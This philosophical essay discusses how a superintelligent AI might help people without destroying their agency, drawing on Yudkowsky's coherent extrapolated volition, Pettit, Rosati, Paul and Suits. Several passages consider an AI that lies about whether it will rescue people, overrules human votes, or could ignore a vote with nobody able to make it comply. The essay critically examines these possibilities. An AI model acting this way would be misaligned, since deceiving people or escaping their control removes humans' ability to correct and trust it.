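In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky asks how a stronger agent can help a weaker one without leaving it nothing to do. He describes living by one's own strength as "squeezing" the future towards the outcomes one prefers. A helper squeezes the same future in roughly the same direction. Human helpers can't foresee most of what will happen, so they leave plenty of room for the other person's own efforts. Even parents can't predict or manipulate a child in fine detail. A superintelligence might control the future so closely that it leaves no room for a person's own efforts.

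Yudkowsky thinks that help this powerful could do two kinds of harm. It could cut the link between a person's choices and what happens to her. It could also be so reliable that she stops feeling any pressure to try. The second harm can happen without the first. The heir to a hundred-million-dollar trust fund can still ruin his life or make something of it, so his choices count, but he may never feel that he needs to get up in the morning. Yudkowsky adds that some heirs turn out well, and that genes have something to do with it.

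Since the loss of motive depends on what people believe, the AI could lie. It could announce that it would never rescue anyone, then rescue people anyway when things got bad. Yudkowsky says this worked poorly for the Federal Reserve chairs Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, presumably because investors guessed that a rescue would come. A superintelligence might be more convincing. He still rejects the lie, because people want to steer their own lives, not merely believe that they do. The AI could also alter people so that reliable help doesn't reduce their motivation, but he would rather try changing their surroundings first.

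### Two ways to give someone a million dollars

Yudkowsky illustrates the first harm with money. Suppose an AI wants a shopkeeper to end up with at least $1,000,000. She earns *E* on her own, and the AI can follow either of two policies.

- Policy A tops her up to $1,000,000 if she falls short, so her total is *E* or $1,000,000, whichever is larger.
- Policy B gives her $1,000,000 whatever she earns, so her total is $1,000,000 + *E*.

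| Her earnings (*E*) | Gift under A | Total under A | Gift under B | Total under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

Under Policy A, each dollar she earns below $1,000,000 reduces the gift by a dollar, like a welfare benefit that the state withdraws at a rate of 100 per cent. Only earnings above that threshold increase her total. Under Policy B, every dollar she earns increases her total by a dollar. Her total is therefore counterfactually dependent on her work, meaning that it would have been different if she had worked more or less. When she earns $999,750, Policy B gives her 4,000 times as much help as Policy A, yet it leaves her more control over the outcome.

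In Yudkowsky's own version, the AI forecasts that the shopkeeper will earn $999,750, hands her $250 in advance and leaves. This version is harder because she can reason about it in two ways. If she now did nothing, she would have only $250, so she could say she earned 99.975 per cent of the money herself. But if she were the sort of person who would do nothing, the AI would have foreseen it and handed her the whole million. Yudkowsky favours the second way of reasoning and connects it with Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor has already put money in a box, or left it empty, according to its forecast of what the player will choose. People disagree about whether the player should treat the contents as depending on her choice. That dispute doesn't matter if the AI waits until the end of the year to top up the shopkeeper's earnings, because then her laziness plainly brings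 the larger gift.

The size of the gift doesn't determine how much control she has. Suppose a third AI wants her to have exactly $1,999,750 and gives her whatever she needs to reach it. If she earns $999,750, it gives her $1,000,000, just as Policy B would. If she had earned nothing, it would have given her $1,999,750. When she earns $999,750, she ends up with the same total under both policies, but her work affects that total only under Policy B.

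Yudkowsky admits it sounds a bit scary that a helpful AI would have to satisfy people who care about how it reached its decision as well as what it did. He replies that people are entitled to care about the process when the process is the point, as it is in living a life but not in curing cancer. A reader of *Free to Optimize* put it more simply, saying that what matters is how the AI would have acted if a shopkeeper had worked more or less hard, and whether her results would have differed in proportion. This seems right, and it means she can object to the AI's policy without having to object to anything hidden inside the machine. People could also find out which policy they live under, since a thousand shopkeepers with different earnings could compare their gifts.

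But Policy B does nothing about the second harm. Suppose she starts with $10,000 and each doubling of her wealth matters equally to her. Without a gift, earning $999,750 would double her wealth between six and seven times. After a gift of $1,000,000, the same earnings would double it about once. Every dollar she earned would still count, but she would have much less reason to open the shop, unless she enjoys running it.

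### A world with better rules

Yudkowsky based his remedy on a legal principle, *stare decisis*, which holds that courts should follow earlier decisions. He had an Orthodox Jewish education and disliked being told that medieval rabbis would always be wiser than modern ones, so when he first heard of the principle, he assumed it reflected the same reverence for the past. He later learned that the usual reason for it is predictability, since people who know how a court will rule can sign contracts and make plans. On this view, a judge has to make the world dependable enough for other people to improve their own part of it, but doesn't have to make it perfect.

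A superintelligence could likewise give people a world with better background rules and then not interfere. The rules would be stable, the same for everyone, and simple enough to learn and use. Yudkowsky expects that people would pray to anything resembling a god, since they pray even when there may be no god to hear them. But engineers don't ask for an exception to gravity when they build an aeroplane. They learn how gravity works and design the wings accordingly. The AI would have to be as unresponsive to individual requests as gravity is, and the quality of people's lives would depend on how well it had chosen the rules at the start.

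Yudkowsky doesn't list any rules, but one might be that severed nerves grow back within a week. This would spare many people from paralysis without making nature unpredictable, as Hick feared a painless paradise would. Climbers who slipped would still fall, but doctors could study the regrowth and acrobats could plan around it.

Besides being stable and treating people equally, a good background rule has to let results vary with what people do. Policy A could be a public rule that applied to everybody forever, and it would still make most people's earnings irrelevant.

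Instead of refusing requests, the AI could offer help and let people decline it. But Yudkowsky argues in *31 Laws of Fun* that an easy way round a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to people who never use it. Everest is some evidence against this, because climbers don't seem to mind that helicopters are available. Still, few people could turn down help for a sick child to preserve the challenge of nursing. Yudkowsky is more convincing about temptation. If the AI is always ready to supply a perfect virtual world or a blissful drug, a person has to refuse it every day of her life, and a single weak moment could end her other plans.

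### A machine that vanishes

In late 2008, Yudkowsky had already described how this arrangement would end. He was debating the future of AI online with the economist Robin Hanson, who suspected him of wanting to put a god in charge. Yudkowsky replied in *What I Think, If Not Why* that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. When he tried to picture what a good superintelligence would do, he imagined it setting up a world with better rules, fading into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were", and finally vanishing when people no longer needed it.

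Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone should program an AI to set rules and withdraw. The programmers would be imposing their own ideals on everyone else, and he thinks his love of independence is no more suitable for that than someone else's socialism. Instead, the AI should work out what people would want on reflection, an approach he calls coherent extrapolated volition. An AI that withdraws is his guess about what they would choose. If they wanted a caretaker who answered prayers, an AI built to his specification would presumably become one.

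It is also unclear when people would stop needing the AI. If nerves regrow only because the AI regrows them, they will stop regrowing when it leaves. It could leave safely only after building its improvements into people's bodies and surroundings, in a form that lasts or that people can maintain. People would also have to be able to stop anyone from building another superintelligence that is less likely to leave. Yudkowsky hopes that humans will gradually become far more intelligent, and the AI's withdrawal makes most sense at the end of that process.

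### Can people learn the rules?

A reader of *Free to Optimize* doubted that the improved rules would be simple enough. "Nobody dies by accident" is easy to state, but no short equation separates accidents from everything else, so something intelligent would have to decide each case. People could then end up living under a fairly friendly alien mind that they couldn't understand. The reader thought it might be better for the system to seem like a person, since human brains are good at predicting people.

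The reply, apparently Yudkowsky's, is that a rule can be complicated to carry out and still be easy to predict. Judges decide cases with extremely complicated brains, yet other people can often predict their rulings because they have the same kind of brain. Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, are mathematically much simpler, but most people find them much harder.

This reply works well for regrowing nerves, because a child could learn the rule however intricate the machinery was. It works less well for accidents, since people would disagree about a drunk man who swims too far from shore. On this reply, a mind cleverer than ours would also be harder to predict, even in this everyday sense. So the AI would have to choose rules that people could understand, and give up some that would otherwise be better.

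Existing law already fails Yudkowsky's test, because nobody can know all of it. The same reply proposes a constitutional limit on the length of the law, so that one person could read all of it in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. Another reader predicted that any set of tax rules worth living under would be well over several dozen pages long. Tax law has to define income, and people will argue about the definition no matter how good their government is. Background rules look most promising for bodies and materials, and least promising for what people owe one another.

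### Whoever picks the rules

Any choice of rules will favour some lives over others. A world where nerves regrow will probably have more acrobats. If a superintelligence could forecast every life under every possible set of rules, it might pick one set because a particular girl would become a surgeon under it. She would study hard and pass her exams, but the AI would have chosen her career before she was born, without ever interfering in her life.

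The best remedy is for the AI to choose with less information. Yudkowsky suggests something like this in the money example, where the recipient minds a gift of $250 less if the AI predicted her total only roughly. An AI could compare sets of rules by how many people would die young or have interesting work, without working out what would happen to anyone in particular. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice as if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. The AI would choose with similar ignorance, but on behalf of other people. The surgeon would still owe a good deal to its choice of rules, but no more than people already owe to laws of nature that suit some talents better than others. However, she would have to trust that the AI hadn't looked at individual outcomes, and an AI that avoids looking will miss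 some disasters it could have prevented.

Hanson's complaint was about the people who build the AI. In a comment on *What I Think, If Not Why*, he said that even a preference for a fair procedure is the programmer's own preference, and that many people would regard an attempt to put the world under its control as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie into equal shares isn't on the same moral level as someone who takes all of it, although both do what they want. He said one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. Another commenter pointed out that Washington had personally crushed a farmers' rebellion against the debt payments his government imposed.

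Hanson is right that fairness alone doesn't make a procedure binding on people who never agreed to it. But nobody agreed to the present rules either. Yudkowsky remarks that if his quiet machine should be called a god who rules over us, then aging and death should be called a malevolent one. Once somebody can change such things, leaving them as they are is also a choice made on behalf of everyone. The builders therefore can't avoid responsibility by doing nothing, though this doesn't show that they may do as they please.

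### Harms the AI could have stopped

An AI that has withdrawn might still notice a boy drowning in a lake. Rescuing him would mean it had begun to answer prayers, but letting him drown would make it look no kinder than Lem's perfect beings.

Yudkowsky can reply that a good set of rules would already have protected the boy. In *31 Laws of Fun*, he suggests making the penalties for mistakes more proportionate. A person who touches a hot stove might get a painful blister, but nobody would look away for two seconds and spend the rest of her life in a wheelchair. If human bodies could survive an hour without air, most drowning children would live without anyone having to watch them. People could still fail at business, lose a friend or play the violin badly, and they often learn from such trouble.

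Yudkowsky is also willing to leave people some greater dangers. Once people are strong enough to harm themselves without outside help, he thinks that stopping them may be too much interference. He suggests that more dangerous options should have more difficult locks, so that anyone able to open one will know what is behind it. This would protect foolish people from themselves, but it wouldn't protect others from a clever person with bad intentions.

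Better physical rules won't help a woman whose husband has locked her in a cellar, either. The AI could adopt a general rule that anyone who calls for help against violence will get it. Like an answered prayer, this help would come to individuals who ask, but so do ambulances, and they don't make the world unpredictable. People need to know beforehand which calls will bring help. Yudkowsky therefore contrasts rules and prayers too sharply, and relaxing the contrast makes his proposal more humane. Reliable rescue might tempt some people to be careless, which is the second harm of help, but that harm is small compared with leaving the woman in the cellar.

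Alicorn, in *local ordinances of fun* (2012), objected that unless someone deceives people about the world they live in, those who are not allowed something will know that this is somebody's fault. A widow today needn't blame anyone for her husband's stroke, but under the AI's rules she would know that the AI could have abolished strokes and chose not to. The AI should therefore leave in place only harms it could justify to the people who suffer them. A failed audition might pass that test, but it is hard to think of a disease that would.

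### A power that could come back

Suppose the AI chooses excellent rules and never interferes again, but keeps the power to do so. On one common view, freedom as non-interference, people are free to do whatever the rules leave open, because nobody is stopping them. On Pettit's view, freedom as non-domination, they are no freer than slaves whose master has gone abroad, because the AI could still interfere whenever it liked.

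Yudkowsky's comparison with nature doesn't help here. Gravity restricts people severely without subjecting them to anyone's will, whereas the AI keeps to its rules only as long as it chooses to.

His best answer is that the AI would eventually vanish. Once gone, it couldn't interfere with anybody, and its rules would be something like a landscape that people inherit. This would end the AI's domination completely, but a human tyrant could still come along afterwards, and there would be nobody left to stop him. It also wouldn't help people who live before the AI vanishes, which might not happen for a very long time.

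People would need some control over the AI in the meantime. Pettit accepts that interference doesn't dominate a person who controls it. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he gives the example of someone who hands a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her not to give it back without a day's notice. When she refuses him a drink that evening, she is following his own instructions. Similarly, people could have the right to change the AI's rules by a vote that takes effect ten years later, which would give everyone time to adjust. They would also get some practice in governing themselves, because a foolish vote would have consequences.

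Sparrow would point out that the friend with the key is no stronger than the man who wants a drink. But a superintelligence could ignore the vote, and nobody could make it comply. If he is right, people couldn't have both its protection and complete freedom from its power, and someone with a curable cancer would probably take the protection first.

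## Coherent extrapolated volition and growth that is predicted, not lived

Yudkowsky's AI would take its background rules from what people would want on reflection. An AI that could work this out could also look beyond those rules, predict what people would conclude after centuries of learning and argument, and act on their conclusions before anyone had reached them. In his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence do what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and "had grown up farther together".

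The last phrase describes growth that nobody has gone through. If the AI can get the benefit of that growth by calculating it, then premise 1 is true of at least one thing people grow for, knowing what to want.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses it is in box A, and asks for box A. His helper knows it is in box B, so handing him A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky says Fred's *decision* is for A but his *volition* is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

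The helper could give Fred box B, explain his mistake, or quietly move the diamond into box A. Yudkowsky also mentions letting Fred open the wrong box, so that he learns to choose more carefully. That would improve Fred's judgement the most, but he wouldn't get the diamond.

In a harder version of the question, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and he has to say what code a benevolent AI should run. He would need years of education and answers to moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. He could become any of several future Freds, who would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky's superintelligence would build a model of his mind and work out what he would want at the end of that process, without putting him through it.

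The AI would also have to model everybody else, since people change one another's minds and Yudkowsky doesn't want to know what Fred would become alone in a padded cell. It would look for wishes that many people's extrapolated selves share, and give more weight to strong and settled ones, so a firm wish of 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent. It would leave alone matters on which those selves don't agree. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a rogue machine from turning people into paperclips, but they wouldn't agree on pizza toppings.

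The best argument for acting on predicted growth is that other people suffer while we mature. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and Yudkowsky suspects that something ordinary today will horrify our descendants, perhaps keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school. He wants the AI to discover this early, so that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". If such an AI had existed in 1700 and let slave-owners mature at their own pace, slavery would have continued for more than a century, and their moral education would not have justified that.

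### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far the AI should trust its extrapolation. The first, *spread*, is unpredictability. A woman might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. The second, *muddle*, is self-contradiction. She might not want the banana if she got it, but might complain if she didn't.

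*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. Fred would accept box B as soon as someone told him where the diamond was, so the distance is short. Suppose he also decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people. The AI can see that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by his decision if he hated Steve less. The distance here is medium because convincing him might take a lot of education and argument. At a long distance, the wish would be incomprehensible to him.

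Growth tends to increase distance. A six-year-old boy can't understand why he will one day enjoy a slow film about a divorce. So the AI should be slowest to act on the wishes that people would need the most growth to reach.

It should be especially slow to act on a predicted "yes". Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. This would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not filling people's lives with cheesecake. He thinks preventing a narrow range of futures takes less influence over people than steering them into one. If a society could develop in 1,000 ways, a mistaken command to follow one of them rules out the other 999, while a mistaken veto rules out only one.

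A veto also leaves people to choose for themselves among the remaining options, but vetoes can add up, as the bans of Williamson's humanoids did. Yudkowsky partly guards against this by requiring more agreement for a veto that rules out a wider range of futures. That would work only if the AI counted all its vetoes together. He wasn't sure the AI should start with these rules, because they could make it too hard for humanity to replace a bad design.

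### Knowing where growth leads

Suppose Nora is seventeen and furious with her father, and the AI predicts that she will forgive him when she is forty. The prediction might give the AI a reason to stop her from burning his letters. But it doesn't make her forgive him, and hearing it probably won't either. To get a Nora who has forgiven him, the AI has to either edit her mind or let her live through the years in between.

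Predicting growth therefore doesn't supply everything that growth produces. It makes living through the growth unnecessary only for finding out what to do. That would still be a large loss, since people spend much of their lives trying to find out what to do, and most of moral philosophy is about the same question.

Yudkowsky writes that we should still "invent our own philosophies", because otherwise we might someday ask our extrapolated volition a question and receive the reply, "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition." The AI predicts what people would conclude if they kept thinking, so if they stop thinking and only consult the AI, it has no thinking left to extrapolate.

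This is circular, but the AI could avoid the problem by extrapolating from people as they were before they began to rely on it. Its answers would then rest on one generation's habits of thought and would presumably suit later generations less and less. People who wanted guidance that still suited them would have to keep thinking.

Yudkowsky wants the AI to "shut up and help", without arguing with people or even showing them its reasoning. He says he wouldn't feel obliged to change his opinions if it disagreed with him, because he needs to make his own decisions to grow up. But if the AI forbids something and won't say why, people can't learn from the reason, and they will find it hard to judge whether the AI has made a mistake. He doesn't discuss this problem.

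### Atkins's objection and the breathing space

Samantha Atkins, whose questions Yudkowsky answers at the end of the essay, objected that his AI would still be a solution from outside humanity, an alien "gift" that fixed what people couldn't, whether or not anyone called it a parent. She asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself until it could solve its own problems.

In one of his two replies, Yudkowsky said that the programmers and their donors are human and intend the AI to fix things, so humanity would be solving its own problems "on a highly abstract level". This doesn't answer Atkins. If one villager hires a builder to repair every house, the village has better houses, but none of the villagers has learned to build.

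He also gave a better reply, which is that people would live under the AI's arrangements only for a while, to give them "a breathing space to grow up". Outside help can still leave people to grow by themselves, as a plaster cast leaves a bone to heal itself. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want the AI to give civilisation emergency first aid and leave humanity's work and future to humanity. Atkins's alternative also faces the difficulty that Zubon raised about the Culture, since people wouldn't all improve at the same speed.

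Yudkowsky expects the AI's authority to give way gradually to direct voting. People's present decisions would carry some weight from the start, but the AI could overrule them if it predicted that people would later be horrified. As people became wiser, their choices would come closer to what they would choose on reflection, and then "their direct vote could determine their volition". He likes that this transition follows from the proposal itself, so nobody has to program in a date for the AI to give up its authority.

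But the AI would judge whether people were wise enough. If it accepted only the votes it agreed with, voting would change nothing. For the shift to matter, the AI would have to honour votes it considered mistaken, as a parent eventually has to honour a grown child's choices.

Even before then, the AI would have to leave some matters for people to decide. Yudkowsky says that parts of the future may depend on choices humanity hasn't yet made, and that the AI should keep those options open. In a later remark quoted on LessWrong, he says that where an extrapolation could reach several different outcomes, the AI should "not try to decide itself". Living through the growth still has a point in these cases, because it determines which of the possible answers becomes ours.

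Yudkowsky's proposal has also become a longer-term goal. Arbital describes it as far too difficult for a first superintelligence and suggests that people start with a more limited AI that removes the most urgent dangers. They could then attempt coherent extrapolated volition with a second AI.

### When a prediction is a person

To find out whether Nora will forgive her father, an AI might simulate her brain in complete detail from the age of seventeen to forty. If minds depend only on how a brain processes information, the simulation would be a person. That person would be angry for twenty-three years and then forgive him. The AI would have its answer only because somebody had lived through the growth.

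Yudkowsky hopes that less detailed models can predict people's choices without creating conscious simulations, just as people often predict what their friends will do without creating conscious copies of them. But he accepts that a ban on conscious simulations may limit how accurately the AI can predict individuals and might bias the results. It could even stop the AI from predicting what people would decide about which simulations are conscious.

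A reader's comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, quotes Banks on this difficulty, which he calls the Simming Problem in his Culture novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*. Advanced societies in the novel can answer most questions about the future with equations, but sometimes they have to model individuals so closely that the models hope and suffer. Switching the models off afterwards would amount to genocide, so most societies either avoid making them or leave them running indefinitely.

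If only a person can show exactly how a person will develop, prediction has an intrinsic limit. But we can calculate which day of the week a date will fall on in a thousand years without counting through the days in between, and human development may allow a similar shortcut. Nobody knows whether it does, though the rough predictions we already make about one another suggest at least a partial one.

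### Errors that double

Chance also limits prediction. Suppose an AI measures the state of the world with an error of one part in 10^12, and the error doubles every day. Since 2^40 is about 1.1 × 10^12, after about 40 days the error is as large as the thing measured, and the forecast is worthless. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would add only about 10 days, because 2^10 is about a thousand. A fifty-year forecast would need an initial error of about one part in 10^5,500.

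No instrument could measure that well. Quantum physics also makes some events, such as the exact moment a particular atom decays, unpredictable however good the instruments are. Chaotic systems can magnify tiny differences into large ones. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody could predict people perfectly with any amount of computing power. For example, he thinks nobody could foresee that someone will walk into a certain barbershop in Spokane five years from now.

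The daily doubling is only an illustration, though, and not every error grows. Forecasters can't tell Londoners whether it will rain on a given day next July, but they can say that July will be warmer than January. An AI might be unable to predict whom Fred will marry but still predict with near certainty that he would regret killing Steve. Yudkowsky expects predictions about whole populations to be the most reliable. His AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would come to accept some proposition, without being able to predict how any particular person would reach that view.

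Machines can already make short-range predictions of this kind. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model interviews with 1,052 people and had it answer survey questions as each person would. The model matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. It generally predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did.

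These models predict people roughly as they are now, and researchers can check the predictions. The only way to check a prediction of what humanity would think after growing up for another thousand years would be to wait. An AI that was wrong about this could act on its mistake for a long time before anyone noticed.

Chaos protects people less than it may seem to, because a power that can control events doesn't need to predict them. A driver on a windy road can't foresee the gusts, but she stays in her lane by steering back after each one. An AI could make Fred a surgeon in the same way, with small adjustments over twenty years, even if it couldn't predict at the start which adjustments he would need.

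Unpredictability therefore doesn't refute premise 1 when the AI has already chosen the result. But steering Fred doesn't reveal where he would have gone by himself, and the more the AI steers him, the less it can learn about this from his life. Coherent extrapolated volition requires knowing where people would go, so the AI can't replace prediction with control.

### Advice from a perfect self

Even a reliable forecast of Nora at her wisest wouldn't show that the present Nora should do what her wisest self wants. Philosophers reached this problem before Yudkowsky did. Henry Sidgwick and Peter Railton, among others, had explained what is good for a person as roughly what she would want if she were fully informed. Rosati (1995) calls this fully informed self an "Ideal Advisor", who has a "bird's-eye perspective" on all the lives a person could lead.

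crazy88 and Muehlhauser point out that these accounts resemble Yudkowsky's proposal, since an AI might have to extrapolate individuals before it could extrapolate humanity. They add an important difference. The philosophers were trying to define what is good for someone, so a single clear counterexample could sink their theory. An AI needs only a good enough estimate.

Connie Rosati's first objection is that a person may not care about what her adviser cares about. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, but if the woman has none herself, the adviser's wishes may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

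This is a point in favour of lived growth. The adviser's reasons make sense to someone who has already become more empathetic, but a woman who receives only the conclusion will see it as an arbitrary order. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) replies to Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motives, so a woman who wishes she were kinder already has a reason to listen. Yudkowsky's phrase about the people we wish we were appeals to ideals in much the same way. Neither gives a reason to a woman who has no such wish, although her friends' feelings may be reason enough to stop her.

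Rosati also doubts that the idea of the adviser is coherent. To compare a life of close attention to others with a life of cheerful insensitivity, the adviser would have to appreciate both fully. Only a sensitive person can appreciate the first, and only an insensitive person can appreciate the second. The adviser would therefore have to change character to appreciate each, and would have no settled character from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks this shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that a theory could avoid the difficulty by asking what the woman would want if she knew as much as *she* was capable of knowing.

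Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach unworkable. As crazy88 and Muehlhauser set out his objections, a person's outlook keeps changing, so she has many ideal selves, who may give conflicting advice. If one self tried to live every life in turn, forgetting each before starting the next, the sudden return of all the memories might distort its judgement or drive it mad. A self that had known perfection might also decide that its ordinary counterpart would be better off dead.

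The two essayists answer most of this with a parliament, an idea borrowed from Bostrom. The AI would model many versions of Nora that had developed along different paths, and let them vote and trade votes. No version would have to live more than one life, but that also means none could compare all the lives from experience. A commenter also asked why a parliament should settle disputes inside one person when people don't accept it as a final answer to their disputes with each other.

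Thomas Cederborg pointed out another weakness in a parliament of all humanity. Suppose the parliament picks a random member to be dictator if negotiations fail. If 1 per cent of members want to create a hell that is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the expected value of failure is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. Everyone else would then give up almost anything to reach a deal with that 1 per cent. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out a random dictator as the fallback.

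In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky suggested that the adviser who recommends death is making a human mistake. People feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains, so a perfect self would see an ordinary life as a terrible loss. A better model would measure how good the life is for the person living it. Another commenter thought the obvious advice would be to raise the ordinary person to the adviser's level. That is kinder than death, but somebody else would again be installing the person's growth.

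### Experiences that people have to have

Another objection is that nobody can judge the value of some experiences without having them. Sobel's example, which he recalls in a later article, is a first kiss. An adviser who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a first one would be like, because only someone who has never kissed anyone can have a first kiss. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general point that the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A mind without those limitations might be a poor judge of a life that has them.

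In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) says that accounts based on informed desires are still the most plausible available. He compares them to an ice-cream tasting in which people clean their palates between flavours. The organisers have no favourite in mind and only want the tasters to respond to what each flavour is really like.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach a person something she couldn't have learned in any other way, and that some also change what she cares about most. Having a child can do both. According to Paul, a woman can't decide whether to have a child by imagining motherhood, because she doesn't know what it will be like for her, and her priorities will have changed by the time she finds out.

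An AI could still predict whether she would be glad she had the child. It might do this by studying her brain and the lives of millions of other parents, without knowing what motherhood feels like. So Paul's argument doesn't show that the AI would give bad advice. But Yudkowsky admits a related difficulty. His AI would have to value people's conscious experiences without having any itself, which he compares to modelling how things get wet "without modeling any water".

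Being glad afterwards isn't always good evidence, either. Yudkowsky remarks that if he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a great idea, and he doesn't want an AI to treat this as a reason to give it to him. Both the addict and the mother approve of what changed them. An AI that trusts people's judgement after a change has to trust the addict's too, but if it trusts only their judgement beforehand, it may keep them from changes they would have been right to welcome.

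Yudkowsky's answer is to proceed in steps. The AI predicts what Nora would count as wiser if she knew more, then what that wiser Nora would count as wiser still, and so on, so that each version of her approves the change to the next. This rules out heroin addiction, assuming Nora would never choose it. It may also rule out some good changes, since people sometimes learn most from things they would never have agreed to. And if Nora could take several different first steps, each may lead to a different final self, and she would approve of whichever one she became.

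Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask themselves whether they want to discover who they would become. For someone who has a child partly for that reason, even a perfect forecast can't replace the experience. She could learn from it that she will be happy, but she would have to raise the child to find out what that happiness is like.

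## Suits's utopia of games and the value of achievement

Games are a simpler example than parenthood of something people have to do for themselves. A golfer wants the ball to end up in the hole, but she doesn't want anyone to carry it there. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo, imagined a future in which machines supply everything and people spend their lives playing games, and claimed this would be the best possible life. If he was even partly right, premise 3 is false, because some activities are worth doing even when nobody needs their results.

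The book retells Aesop's fable about an ant who works all summer and a grasshopper who plays and then starves. Suits takes the grasshopper's side, and The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”* (2026) quotes his reason. Prudent people give up something good, such as leisure, only when they must to get something better, such as food for the winter. Ideally they would give up nothing. So prudent work aims at a world where nobody has to work, and it can't be what makes life worth living. Suits in effect accepts premise 3 for work and rejects it for play.

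### What makes golf a game

Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four elements, which golf illustrates:

- The *goal* is to get a ball into a hole. Suits calls this goal "prelusory", from the Latin for play, because people can describe it and reach it without playing golf.
- The *permitted means* are strokes with a club.
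- The *rules* forbid easier means, such as walking down the fairway and dropping the ball in by hand.
- The *attitude* is the golfer's willingness to accept these rules because she can't play golf without them.

In *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas 2006), Thomas Hurka shows why the attitude matters with the example of a farmer who harvests his field by hand because he can't afford a machine. The farmer is using inefficient means, but he isn't playing a game, because he would rather have the machine.

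An AI could put the ball in the hole at any time, but it couldn't play the hole for the golfer. Suits similarly argues that someone who breaks the rules to take the pot has stopped trying to win and is trying to get money instead. Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* describes a talk in which Suits imagined a football team obsessed with labour-saving devices. The team finally decides to slaughter any opponents who come onto the field. It can then score at will, but it is no longer playing football.

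An AI therefore can't give someone a victory, just as it can't give them the earned character Hick describes, but this limit matters only if winning a game is worth something.

### Houses that nobody needs

In Suits's utopia, technology meets every need. As Mitchell describes it, people travel, talk and lie on beaches until they tire of it, then turn to games. Many of these games were their ancestors' jobs. People do scientific research for its own sake, and one character, who could order a house by telepathy, takes up carpentry because it requires more skill. Suits concludes that playing games is the highest good, because people would mainly play games if they never had to do anything for the sake of something else.

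This conclusion is too strong. In a popular article, Hurka (2019) points out that pleasure, understanding and love are also good, and Suits's utopians could have all three. A father who reads to his daughter isn't trying to overcome an unnecessary obstacle, and his evening is no worse for that.

Yorke (2019), in *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*, objects that people today can't imagine a culture without practical needs, so they have no good reason to believe that its games would be the ideal way to live. He would keep the utopia only as an ideal to guide the games we design and play now. His objection is weaker against the more modest claim that *some* games would be worth playing for people who needed nothing. People often choose to play games when they have free time and their immediate needs are met, which is some evidence for this claim.

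Suits also held, according to Yorke, that a game someone has to play, for whatever reason, isn't really a game. If the utopians took up carpentry only to escape unbearable boredom, it would be a treatment for boredom, and an AI could offer them a better one. Suits's argument therefore works only if the utopians like carpentry, and don't just dread having nothing to do.

Suits himself raises a doubt at the end. Some of his utopians come to believe that "if their lives were merely games, then those lives were scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves, and then others, that houses built by people are more valuable than houses built by computers, and eventually they outlaw the computers. In time everyone regards carpentry and science as vital tasks, and games once again only fill the gaps between serious activities.

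He describes the first of these people as deluding themselves, but their descendants aren't deluded, because once the computers are gone, families really do need carpenters to keep out the rain. The utopians make their work important by making life worse for everyone, including people who were happy with games. Whether their original dissatisfaction was a mistake depends on what is good about building a house that nobody needs.

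### Hurka on difficulty

Hurka answers that difficult activities are good in themselves. His more intuitive reason is that difficulty seems to make something an achievement. Building a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale, and tying a shoelace isn't an achievement for someone without a disability. His other reason comes from Nozick's experience machine, whose users he thinks lack a rational connection to reality. A person can have this connection through knowledge, when her beliefs match the world, or through achievement, when she makes the world match her aims.

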